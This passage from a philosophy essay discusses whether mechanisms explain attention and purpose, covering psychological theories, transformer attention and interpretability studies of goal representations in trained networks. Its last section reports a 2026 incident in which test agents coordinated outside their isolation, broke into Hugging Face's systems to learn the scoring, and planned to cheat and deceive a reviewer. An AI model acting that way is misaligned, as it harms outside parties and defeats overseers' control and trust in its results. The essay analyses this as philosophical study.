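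Predictive success also doesn't show whether a purpose is a thing's own or was assigned to it. We can predict a torpedo's behavior very well by assuming that it wants to hit the ship, and the prediction would be the same whether the goal was the torpedo's or only the navy's. Dennett could accept this, since he saw no sharp line between original and borrowed intentionality. Jonas could not accept it, because a torpedo can be perfectly predictable without anything mattering to it.

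## Whether attention is a mechanism

A homing torpedo picks out the sound of a ship's propellers from the other noises in the sea, yet few people would say that it pays attention. Perhaps it does, or perhaps attention takes more than picking something out. Attention is a good test for mechanical accounts because the word is now used for a process in the brain, a calculation in language models and, by Simone Weil, a moral discipline.

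### Filters and competitions

The American psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. He described it as the mind taking possession, "in clear and vivid form", of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. He added that it involves withdrawing from some things to deal effectively with others.

The first modern theories concentrated on how people withdraw attention from some things. In 1953 Colin Cherry, a British engineer, played a different spoken message into each ear and asked listeners to repeat one of them aloud. They could do this, but people doing such tasks can say little about the other message beyond simple features such as its pitch. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained this in 1958 with ideas from telephone engineering. He proposed that one system in the brain registers the simple properties of everything that reaches the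 senses, and that a filter then lets one message through to a second system, which works out meanings but can handle only a little at a time.

If the filter stopped the other message before the brain had worked out any of its meaning, nobody should notice their own name in it. But about a third of listeners did in Neville Moray's 1959 experiments. Other psychologists therefore proposed that the brain works out the meaning of nearly everything and only then selects what reaches awareness and memory. A late filter cannot fully explain attention either, because what people attend to changes activity even in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*. Nilli Lavie suggested that the filter's position depends on the task, because a demanding task uses up the brain's capacity early and an easy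 one leaves some for distractions.

A competition can select without any bottleneck, since it can produce a winner however many competitors the brain is able to handle. In the theory of *biased competition*, which Robert Desimone and John Duncan published in 1995, the things in view compete for the responses of the same nerve cells, and the current task tips the balance. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second for a red bar and 10 times for a green one. With both in view it might fire 25 times, the average. If the animal then has to watch the green bar, the red one might count for only a tenth of the average:

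0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13

The cell now responds almost as if the red bar were gone. These figures are invented, but recordings from monkeys show the same pattern. A sudden flash can also shift the response, so the theory covers attention drawn by a stimulus as well as attention that someone directs.

Supporters of the theory disagree about where attention is in this process. Some identify it with the signal that biases the competition, which would make it a component that researchers could hope to find. Others think that any part of the competition can bias any other, and that the whole competition does the selecting.

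### One mechanism or many

If attention were a single mechanism, people who were good at one attention task should be good at others. *How do we measure attention?* describes a test of this in which Huang and colleagues gave 257 people 17 tasks from attention research. People who did well on one of the nine tasks that the researchers considered most important did tend to do well on the other eight. One statistical factor accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in scores, and the other 65 per cent was specific to the individual tasks.

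This is some evidence for a common mechanism, but not very strong. Abilities can be correlated without sharing a dedicated mechanism. For example, people who run fast also tend to jump far because they are generally fit. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks that require sustained attention, which means watching for something over a long period. When Skogsberg and colleagues gave 222 people a different set of 11 tasks, they found four clusters of abilities, one of which was sustained attention.

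Some psychologists would give up the idea of an attention system. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, argue that the word covers too many abilities for any one mechanism to explain, from searching a scene to doing two things at once. They also think the word encourages circular explanations. We might say that a driver noticed a cyclist because she was paying attention, when our only evidence of her attention is that she noticed the cyclist.

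Their main example is the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. Damage there often leaves patients unaware of one side of space, which suggests that the region directs attention. But it also helps to plan movements, and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether its cells reflect attention or the intention to act. Hommel and colleagues think this is a bad question, because the brain does not separate the two. For instance, preparing to grasp something makes people better at spotting an object of an unusual size, and preparing to point makes them better at spotting one in an unusual place. On this view, selectivity is a by-product of controlling a body, and research should start with the mechanisms of control.

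Ruth Rosenholtz, a vision scientist, told a symposium that she had banned the word "attention" from her laboratory for a year. The Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* (2024) summarises the symposium. She suspects that some experiments on attention have measured the limits of peripheral vision instead. Her article *Visual attention in crisis* lists many of the kinds of attention that researchers have proposed, including several small "spotlights" that follow moving objects.

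The philosopher Wayne Wu accepts much of this criticism but draws a different conclusion. In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (2025), he writes, "Attention is not an explainer. It is what we are trying to explain." He had argued in *We know what attention is!* (2024) that the standard experiments share one conception of attention. His entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states this conception as a sufficient condition for attention. If a subject mentally selects something in order to perform a task, the subject attends to it. Cherry's listeners met this condition because they selected words in order to repeat them. Someone who recalls one of several coloured circles in order to say whether it has changed also meets it, by attending to a memory.

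Wu also separates two claims that scientists often confuse, that attention *is* a certain mechanism and that it *results from* one. Some theorists make the first, stronger claim, including Jakob Hohwy, who holds that attention is nothing but the brain's adjustment of how much weight to give each signal, according to how reliable it expects the signal to be. For example, a driver in thickening fog relies more on her ears. Critics reply that it is hard to explain some of the attention that people direct at will in this way.

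Wu's distinction answers much of the sceptics' case. Flight is real even though bees, gulls and aeroplanes stay in the air by different means. But his conception may not cover everything people call attention. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* (2020) relates only about half of the word's current meanings to selection.

### Attending as a way of doing something

If attention is what the mechanisms produce, we still need to know what attention is. Wu starts from a problem every agent has, which is that it can nearly always respond to several things in several ways. In an old fable, a hungry donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because nothing favours either one. For Wu, attending to something is selecting it to guide what one does.

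Carolyn Jennings and Bence Nanay object that someone can squirm at a disgusting sight without selecting among alternatives. Sebastian Watzl objects that people perform some habitual actions without attention. Wu replies that selection and attention are present in these cases even when people don't notice them through introspection. He may be right, but if he allows too much hidden attention, it will be hard to say what could count against his theory.

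Watzl's own theory, which does not tie attention to action, is that attending means giving the parts of one's mental life an order of priority. A man on a train may put his novel ahead of the conversation behind him, and the conversation ahead of the pressure of the seat. Watzl adds that a mind without any such order would have no point of view, so every conscious creature attends. But a system can order things by priority without having a point of view, as a hospital computer does when it ranks patients by urgency.

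Christopher Mole denies that attention is any particular process. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can attend to adding up a bill, listening for a train or catching a ball, and different processes do the work in each case.
2. Whether someone does a thing attentively depends on what else is going on in her mind, and not only on the processes that do the work.
3. So there is no process, or set of processes, whose occurrence simply is attention.

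Mole compares attention with unison in an orchestra. Violinists play in unison when they play the same notes together, and if they don't, adding another player can't create the unison. Similarly, a woman gives the bill her full attention when every mental process that could serve the task is serving only that task. Long before Mole, John Locke likewise treated attention as a "mode" of thinking, much as limping is a mode of walking. A man who limps is walking in a certain way, not doing a second thing as well.

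Mole accepts that full attention is therefore rare, since most people's minds are partly on other things. Yair Levy objects that listening always requires some attention, yet people can listen more or less attentively, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that anything short of unison is only partial attention. Daydreaming raises another difficulty, since Zachary Irving argues that a wandering mind is attentive even though it has no task.

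Mole's argument is a good reason not to look for an attention organ, but it does not show that attention can't be explained mechanically. A mechanism consists of parts and their organisation, and unison is a kind of organisation. We can explain how an orchestra achieves it by describing how each player hears the others and watches the conductor. The explanation might have to differ for each task, as Mole's first step suggests. His argument would be hard to defend if neuroscientists found one process that occurred whenever anyone attended to anything, and whose disruption stopped all attending while leaving the rest of the mind intact. The findings so far do not look like that. Damage to the parietal cortex, for example, affects one side of space much more than the other.

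### Attention in language models

The "attention" in a language model is a mechanism, because engineers designed it. It is the central operation of the *transformer*, a kind of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each fragment of a text as a long list of numbers, and attention adds information from other fragments to that list.

From each fragment's list the model calculates three shorter ones. The *query* represents what kind of information the fragment should collect, the *key* represents what kind it can offer to others, and the *value* is what it passes on. Nobody writes these lists by hand, since training sets the numbers that the model uses to calculate them. The whole operation is

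softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key.

In a simplified example, "tired" in the sentence "The dog left the bone because it was tired" collects information from only three other words. The model compares the query of "tired" with each word's key by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. If the totals are 16 for "dog", 8 for "bone" and 0 for "because", and each key has 64 numbers, the model divides the totals by √64, or 8, to get scores of 2, 1 and 0.

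The softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

| Word | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| bone | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| because | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The model then averages the three values using these weights. If the values begin with 10 for "dog", 20 for "bone" and 30 for "because", the average begins with about 14.2. The model uses this average to update its list for "tired", which now contains some information about the dog. Without the division by 8, "dog" would have received more than 99.9 per cent of the weight.

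This resembles biased competition. The firing rate of 13 was also a weighted average, and in both cases one input can count for more only if others count for less. The query also depends on the text so far, including any instructions from the user, so a task can change the weights much as it does in an animal.

But the softmax gives every word some weight, so it does not withdraw from anything in James's sense. The model as a whole also has no single object of attention. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 separate attention calculations in each, and these 9,216 calculations can differ in which words they weight most. A large weight doesn't even show that a word matters. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that language models often give a great deal of weight to the first fragment of a text, whatever it is. They explained that the weights in each calculation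 have to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no word is particularly relevant.

So the softmax is not attention in Wu's sense, and neither is a single cell's preference for the green bar. If anything in a language-model agent attends, it is the whole agent, for example when it picks out one error message from a long log and starts fixing that error. We can test whether the agent selects the message by moving it or adding distracting ones. It is harder to settle whether the agent selects it *mentally*, because that depends on whether the agent has a mind.

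### Waiting without looking for anything

Weil used "attention" to mean something that Cherry's listeners could have lacked while doing their task perfectly. In a 1942 essay on school studies, she described pupils who frown, hold their breath and stiffen their muscles when their teacher tells them to pay attention, but two minutes later cannot say what they were attending to. Weil thought attention was a "negative effort", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as suspending one's thought and keeping what one knows within reach without letting it decide what one finds. The French word *attention* is close to *attente*, "waiting". Weil distrusted searching because someone eager to find an answer will settle for a false one.

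She believed that struggling with a geometry problem in this way, even without solving it, prepares a person to attend to someone who is suffering. Her example was the Good Samaritan, who stops for an injured stranger. She called his help "just the automatic effect of this moment of attention", so in her view the moral achievement is the attention that precedes it.

This is nearly the opposite of biased competition, in which a person's current task determines which stimulus wins. Suppose a man visits a sick friend to ask for a loan, and listens closely for a good moment to mention it. He attends to his friend's words in Wu's sense, because he selects them to guide what he does, but he is not attending to his friend at all in Weil's sense.

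A mechanism could do some of what Weil asked. We can easily make a transformer less hasty. If we halve the scores of 2, 1 and 0 before applying the softmax, the weights become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the leading word no longer dominates. A system's input can also change its goal. The visitor might hear something in his friend's voice and forget about the loan, and nothing about that seems to defy causal explanation. Weil also held that attention responds to a good beyond the world and depends on grace. Brain studies could neither confirm nor refute that.

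Waiting also has limits. A nurse who looked for nothing in particular might miss a rash that a nurse with a checklist would find. Rowan Williams, a theologian and former Archbishop of Canterbury, admires Weil's account but thinks she comes close to denying that people learn by deliberate trial and error.

### Whether attending forms its objects

Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Williams argues that the senses deliver something unsettled and that attending draws boundaries in it. He rejects the picture of attention as a searchlight that falls on objects already there. On this account, green emerges for an infant learning colours as a useful division of what she sees, and is not something she was already seeing badly. When people's questions change, the boundaries may change too.

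As a claim about perception, this is closer to mechanical theories than it sounds. In the 1980s the psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that different parts of the brain detect colour and shape, so someone looking at a red tomato and a green apple has to match each colour to the right shape. She thought attention does this by selecting one location at a time and binding together the features there. If she was right, attending helps to form objects as we perceive them, and it does so by a mechanism. Some psychologists and philosophers now doubt that the brain has such a binding problem to solve, but their doubts don't support the view of attention as a searchlight.

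Merleau-Ponty's example of the infant is weaker. He put the change at about nine months, but in 2017 Alice Skelton and colleagues reported that babies of four to six months already sort colours into groups such as red, green and blue. Attention may refine these groups, but it probably does not create them.

Williams also suggests that attending to something changes what is possible for it. He draws on the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who holds that a particle has definite properties only when it interacts with something. But in Rovelli's account the interaction can be with any physical thing, and a stone can interact with an electron without attending to it. The suggestion is much more plausible about people. A shy child may say things to a patient listener that she would not say to anyone else, and may discover what she thinks by saying them. A mechanist can treat this as feedback between two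 people.

Williams and Weil both claim that people understand more when they do not decide too early what they are looking for, which experiments can partly test. In 1984 Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel published a study of 74 visits to doctors, in which only 23 per cent of the patients finished saying why they had come. On average the doctors interrupted after 18 seconds, usually to pursue something the patient had just mentioned. The doctors were attending in Wu's sense. To test Weil's claim, researchers could ask some doctors to wait until their patients had finished, and then compare how many serious problems these doctors and the others discovered. They could test a language-model agent in the same way, by having the user mention the real difficulty only late in the conversation, after an easier problem that the agent could start on at once. A good result would be evidence that waiting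 works, though Weil thought we owe it to the patient to listen even when there is nothing more to discover.

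## Whether taking a system apart reveals its purposes

Researchers can observe from outside whether a doctor or a language-model agent waits before acting. Some would rather examine an agent's internal parts to learn what it is aiming at. Critics reply that nobody can tell what the parts are doing without first knowing what the whole is doing. Experiments on a computer chip support the critics, but experiments on trained networks show that inspection can find something very like a goal.

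### Choosing what to explain

In 2007 the American philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion for deciding what belongs to a mechanism. A component is relevant to a behaviour of the whole if:

1. It is a part of the whole.
2. Someone could change the whole's behaviour by intervening on what the component does.
3. Someone could change what the component does by intervening on the whole's behaviour.

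The bacterium's enzyme CheR meets all three conditions. Cells without CheR and its partner CheB stop comparing the present with the past, and making a normal cell climb a gradient changes how fast CheR adds methyl groups. The third condition is meant to exclude things that merely keep the whole going, such as the heart of a woman solving a crossword. Stopping her heart would stop her solving it, but giving her a crossword hardly changes what her heart does.

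The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that nobody can change the behaviour of a whole without changing some of its parts. For example, an experimenter makes a cell climb a sugar gradient by putting sugar on its receptors, so the experiment may show only that one part affects another. The objection is a problem for Craver's account of what makes something a component, but the two kinds of experiment can still be good evidence of which parts are components.

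Both kinds of experiment require the experimenter to know which behaviour to watch. A car's cabin heater is part of the mechanism that keeps the passengers warm, but not of the mechanism that moves the car. The engine's heat contributes to warming the passengers, but is waste when we are explaining how the car moves. We can't tell from the parts alone which behaviour to explain, so decomposition has to start from a description of what the system does.

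That description need not mention a purpose. Neurologists look for the mechanism of epileptic seizures, and Craver's criterion works as well for a seizure as for a memory, although nobody thinks brains are for having seizures. A decomposition can therefore completely and correctly explain a behaviour without showing whether the system was aiming at it.

### A chip and three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried common neuroscience methods on a system engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor found in early home computers. They used a simulation of the processor and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They had a perfect wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record the state of every one.

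"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing the transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A researcher who got this result from a brain might conclude that some of its parts were specifically for playing *Donkey Kong*.

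Jonas and Kording called the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that aren't specific to any game. Suppose that one transistor carries a digit from one column of a sum to the next, and that only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry while starting up. Removing the transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong*, and starting *Donkey Kong* would change what the transistor does. The transistor would meet Craver's conditions and be part of the mechanism that starts the game, but starting the game would not be its purpose.

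Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though none of the transistors Jonas and Kording examined had a direct connection with brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence found some real connections between regions of the chip and missed others. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They also warned against generalising too quickly from chips to brains, which can sometimes make up for damage by shifting work to other regions.

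Even a perfect account of the chip would not include the aim of *Donkey Kong*, which is to rescue a woman from an ape. The chip carries out whatever instructions it receives, and those for *Donkey Kong* are in the game's cartridge. Similarly, the network in a language-model agent can stay the same while its users set it different tasks. To find its current aim, a researcher has to examine its activity during a task as well as its fixed connections.

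Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to identify each network's task from its connections alone, but it did no better than chance. They concluded that networks do not encode goals directly, although they admitted that the program may have been at fault. Running each network on a few examples would probably have been a better way to find out what it had learned.

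### Behaviour before circuits

In the same year as the study of the chip, the neurologist John Krakauer and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for its basis in the brain. Switching cells on and off can show that a behaviour depends on them, but not what the behaviour consists of. They cited the vision scientist David Marr, who said that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

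One example is Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly. A 2007 study by Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues suggested that the disease changes how much effort a movement seems to be worth. When asked to reach at set speeds, patients could move as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but they needed more attempts to produce enough movements at the required speed. So they didn't seem to be slowing down to avoid missing what they were reaching for. A neuroscientist who accepts the effort explanation will look for cells involved in weighing effort, which someone who thought the problem was accuracy would have had no reason to do.

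Krakauer and colleagues are right that the study of behaviour should guide the study of parts, but studying the parts can also guide the study of behaviour. When a system's behaviour fits both a goal and a simple rule, examining its parts may suggest which is more likely, and so which experiment to do next. Trained networks are well suited to this because an experimenter can read and replace any number inside them.

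### A network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner, so heading for the corner worked almost as well as looking for cheese. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even allowing for the number of steps to reach it.

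Halfway through its calculations, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues looked through the grids and found eleven in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing these eleven grids with the same eleven from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the swap changed the network's most likely move at the point of choice in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap still changed the move in 11 per cent, so the grids must carry some information besides the position of the cheese.

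When Mini and colleagues also raised one of the 32,768 numbers, the network often moved to the corresponding part of the maze, even past real cheese. But the edit frequently failed, especially for places far from the usual route to the corner. In small mazes without cheese, the network took each step of the direct path to the chosen square with an average probability of about 0.65, or 0.70 when they edited all eleven grids. At 0.65 per step, the chance of taking ten steps without a wrong move is about 1 in 75. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

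Subtracting the activity pattern that the cheese normally produces made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding more of the pattern had no effect.

Mini and colleagues used both behaviour and inspection to discover the network's targets. Before they inspected the network, its behaviour in altered mazes had suggested that it sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, and they recognised the eleven grids by comparing them with the mazes. Inspection added evidence that the network's route depends on an internal record of where the cheese is, which researchers can change without moving the cheese.

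### Plans for moving boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game from reward and had no component designed to predict the results of its moves. They used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a specific fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, the probes predicted which direction the player would next enter it from and which direction a box would next leave it in.

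These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the marked squares. Some routes grew from both ends at once. The predictions also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five turns before starting, which gave the network more time to calculate.

To find out whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels that had a short solution and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short one. They added the pattern that the probes read as "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the player then solved the puzzle the long way. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The results varied with the layer of the network they edited:

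| Route they tried to change | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can sometimes divert the network from it. The probes' patterns did much better, but in one layer they failed to change the box's route 44 per cent of the time. All 400 levels were rotations and reflections of 50 designs, so they were also less varied than their number suggests.

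Mini and colleagues changed where the maze network was going. Bush and colleagues changed only the route their network took, and it still put the boxes on the marked squares. This network's plan must therefore be at least partly separate from whatever makes it put boxes there.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, sometimes chooses a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line, even though it writes fragment by fragment. They gave it a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

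When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. They also inserted the pattern for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. But they found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

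*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning in a model. An internal state must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later, and it must also cause the model to prepare for that word or idea in what it writes first. Being able to predict the word from the state is not enough, since a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable but does not plan.

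Researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model has to take into account the word that will come after it. Of the five sizes they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion adjustable numbers, chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the models' internal patterns for words like "accountant" made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold often corrected the models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models tended to write anyway.

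Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning with rhyming couplets. The models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

### Stored but not used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what models store at the line break with what they use. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal numbers there, and the probes succeeded with the larger models in all three families tested. Then they replaced those numbers with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, though the rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across five pairs of poems. In every other model it had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it, and did not use the information at the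 line break.

Without the second experiment, the probes would have suggested that all the larger models plan their rhymes at the line break. Steering experiments in *What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) had also changed many models' rhymes, but according to Ma and Rui, most of those models likewise relied on the last word of the line.

In Gemma, Ma and Rui also looked for the attention calculations that carry information about the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any one of them made no measurable difference, but replacing five together reproduced between about three-quarters and nine-tenths of the full effect, depending on the method. Removing parts one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did, can therefore miss a mechanism that is spread across several parts.

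An edit can also change what a system does without changing its goal. One experiment in *ManipScope* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, replaced a controller's internal representations of the future with ones from a run with a different target. This changed the controller's commands but did not establish that it now preferred the other target. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects of similar edits to language models depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the prompt, and can include unintended changes to other behaviour.

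Behaviour can reveal targets that researchers might not think to look for in a system's internal states. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language-model agent walk across a grid to a goal square. By probing its internal states, they recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the goal's. In some grids they left a key that opened nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. A researcher who searched the internal states only for the goal square would not have learned that the agent also moved towards the key.

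### A target and its owner

In the most successful of these experiments, researchers find a state that represents an outcome and steers the system towards it. When they edit that state, the system uses its ordinary abilities to reach the new outcome, at least sometimes. This helps with Scheffler's case of the cat waiting at an empty mousehole. The edited network moves to a square without any cheese because one of its grids marks that square as if cheese were there.

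A car's satellite navigation also has a state like this. An engineer could find where the device stores its destination and overwrite it, and the device would work out a route to the new place, avoiding closed roads if necessary. But the destination is still the driver's, and nobody would say that the device wants to get there. So finding such a state in a system isn't enough to show that the purpose belongs to the system.

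The fact that a goal can be edited also doesn't show that it belonged to someone else. If surgeons could remove the hunger striker's wish to see the prisoner released by changing a few connections in her brain, the wish would still be hers until they did.

Part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Someone who examined only the mouse's brain might never find anything specifically about cheese. They would have to look at what the mouse eats, or how it learned to search, to see why cheese matters.

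The maze network raises the same problem when it goes past the cheese to the corner. Its trainers would call this a mistake, because they wanted it to find cheese. The grids that track the cheese show one of the network's targets, but they don't show that the cheese is the right target and the corner the wrong one. A philosopher who explains functions by selection would look at the training, but the cheese and the corner nearly always coincided there, as flies and small dark things did for the frog. Hans Jonas would say that the network has not failed at any purpose of its own, since it needs neither the cheese nor the corner.

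## Whether machine agents have purposes of their own

In July 2026 hundreds of language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In the test, each agent had to get past the defences of a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

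OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains the attack by the agents' apparent goals. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the scoring program pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn there how the scoring worked.

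### What the motives explain

Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any of the tasks, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). They could work out the right string without breaking into anything, and would have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about the test, and they expected the scorer to review the record of their work and reject a string obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days trying to pass it by deception, much as Scheffler's cat waited at an empty mousehole. Their behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning what they believed, because there was no check for it to respond to.

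In principle, someone with a complete list of the model's computations could predict every word the agents wrote. But the list alone would not show that hundreds of runs, with different tasks and different wording, had the same aim, or what would have stopped them. If the investigators are right, the agents would have turned to any other company that seemed to hold the same information, and any agent that learned there was no check would have handed in its answers and left Hugging Face alone. Nobody tested these predictions. One agent, which coordinated much of the work, hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test's targets. It sent others to look, and seemed to lose interest when they found no connection. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of computing budget.

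Davidson's challenge, that having a reason for an action does not show that the reason caused it, applies here too. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that appeared in the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found an interest in the scoring in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Most of the agents therefore had at least two reasons. The model classified the scoring as the main motive of about 60 agents, but the investigators did not have time to check this carefully, and they had noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Better evidence is that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so they had little reason to steal one.

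One of the investigators also wrote about the agents' "motivations" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task. This fits most of what happened, but some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Several of them thought they had already ruined their own chances of success, so they had little to lose. An agent with better prospects called off a similar experiment after estimating that the risk outweighed the benefit.

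The investigators need not conclude from this that the agents had real motives. On Dennett's view, the agents would have motives if attributing motives to them predicts what they do. Anyone who thinks motives must be inner causes also needs to know whether the agents' written reasoning produced their actions. Some language models store a rhyme that they do not use, and an agent might similarly write down a reason that has no effect. An experimenter could test this by changing the written reasoning partway through a run and checking whether the agent's actions change.

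### What training by reward selects

If reward selects behaviour as natural selection selects traits, it may give an agent functions. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that training by reward also gives an agent goals, but that supervised learning, in which trainers supply the correct output for each input, does not. A spam filter trained this way meets the criteria for agency that Butlin takes from Fred Dretske, because it has learned to produce different outputs for different inputs. But it has not learned to produce an output for the sake of its consequences.

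Imagine an agent that has to repair a program. It succeeds 30 per cent of the time if it guesses at once, and 80 per cent of the time if it first opens a log of errors. A repair earns 1 point and opening the log costs 0.1. On average, opening the log is worth

0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

against 0.3 for guessing. Training by reward will therefore make the agent open logs, although opening one earns nothing in itself. A supervised learner would open the log only if its trainers had marked that as the correct output.

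While a language model is learning to predict existing text, its guesses don't affect what comes next. On Butlin's account, it should have no goals at that stage and should acquire them only when its developers reward it for completing tasks. The account therefore makes goals depend on a model's history. A model that had only learned to imitate people who open logs might behave exactly like one that had been rewarded for completing tasks, but it would lack goals because of its history, as Swampman would.

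*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the LessWrong forum, is more cautious about systems trained by reward. It rates several common reasons for calling them agents as weak, including that a system's behaviour affects what it learns from next. But it counts the resemblance between reward training and learning in animal brains as some evidence that they are agents.

If OpenAI rewarded its model for passing scores, then on a selection theory the July agents had the function of obtaining passing scores, as the boat in the lagoon had the function of scoring points. OpenAI did not want agents to pass by cheating, and its instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any flaw other than the specified one. The agents were therefore pursuing something that nobody had assigned to them, but that does not make it their own purpose. People who cut across a lawn can wear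 a path that leads to the library. Nobody assigned the path that use, but it would be odd to call reaching the library the path's own purpose.

### Whether anything is at stake

Jonas would say that the agents, like the path, have nothing to lose. An agent's run ends whether it passes or fails, and the test leaves the model unchanged. The July agents looked after some of their equipment by backing up their notes and setting up programs to watch for interruptions. But they did not make or repair the chips they ran on, which OpenAI's staff and suppliers kept running. The agents would presumably score close to zero on López-Díaz and Gershenson's measure of self-maintenance.

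Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs. One of them had a large budget left but concluded that its chances were already so poor that the sacrifice was rational. Such decisions don't show that agents lose nothing when their runs end, since honeybees also die for their colonies and have much to lose.

It is also unclear how much was sacrificed, because that depends on what we count as the agent. About 95 per cent of the agents were runs of a single model. If the agent is the run, it gave up everything it had left. If it is the model, it gave up almost nothing, since the model was still running in about a thousand other places. If it is the whole group, the loss was more like an animal's loss of a few skin cells. With animals, we can usually identify the agent by asking what maintains itself. None of these candidates does, so we would have to choose between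 them on other grounds.

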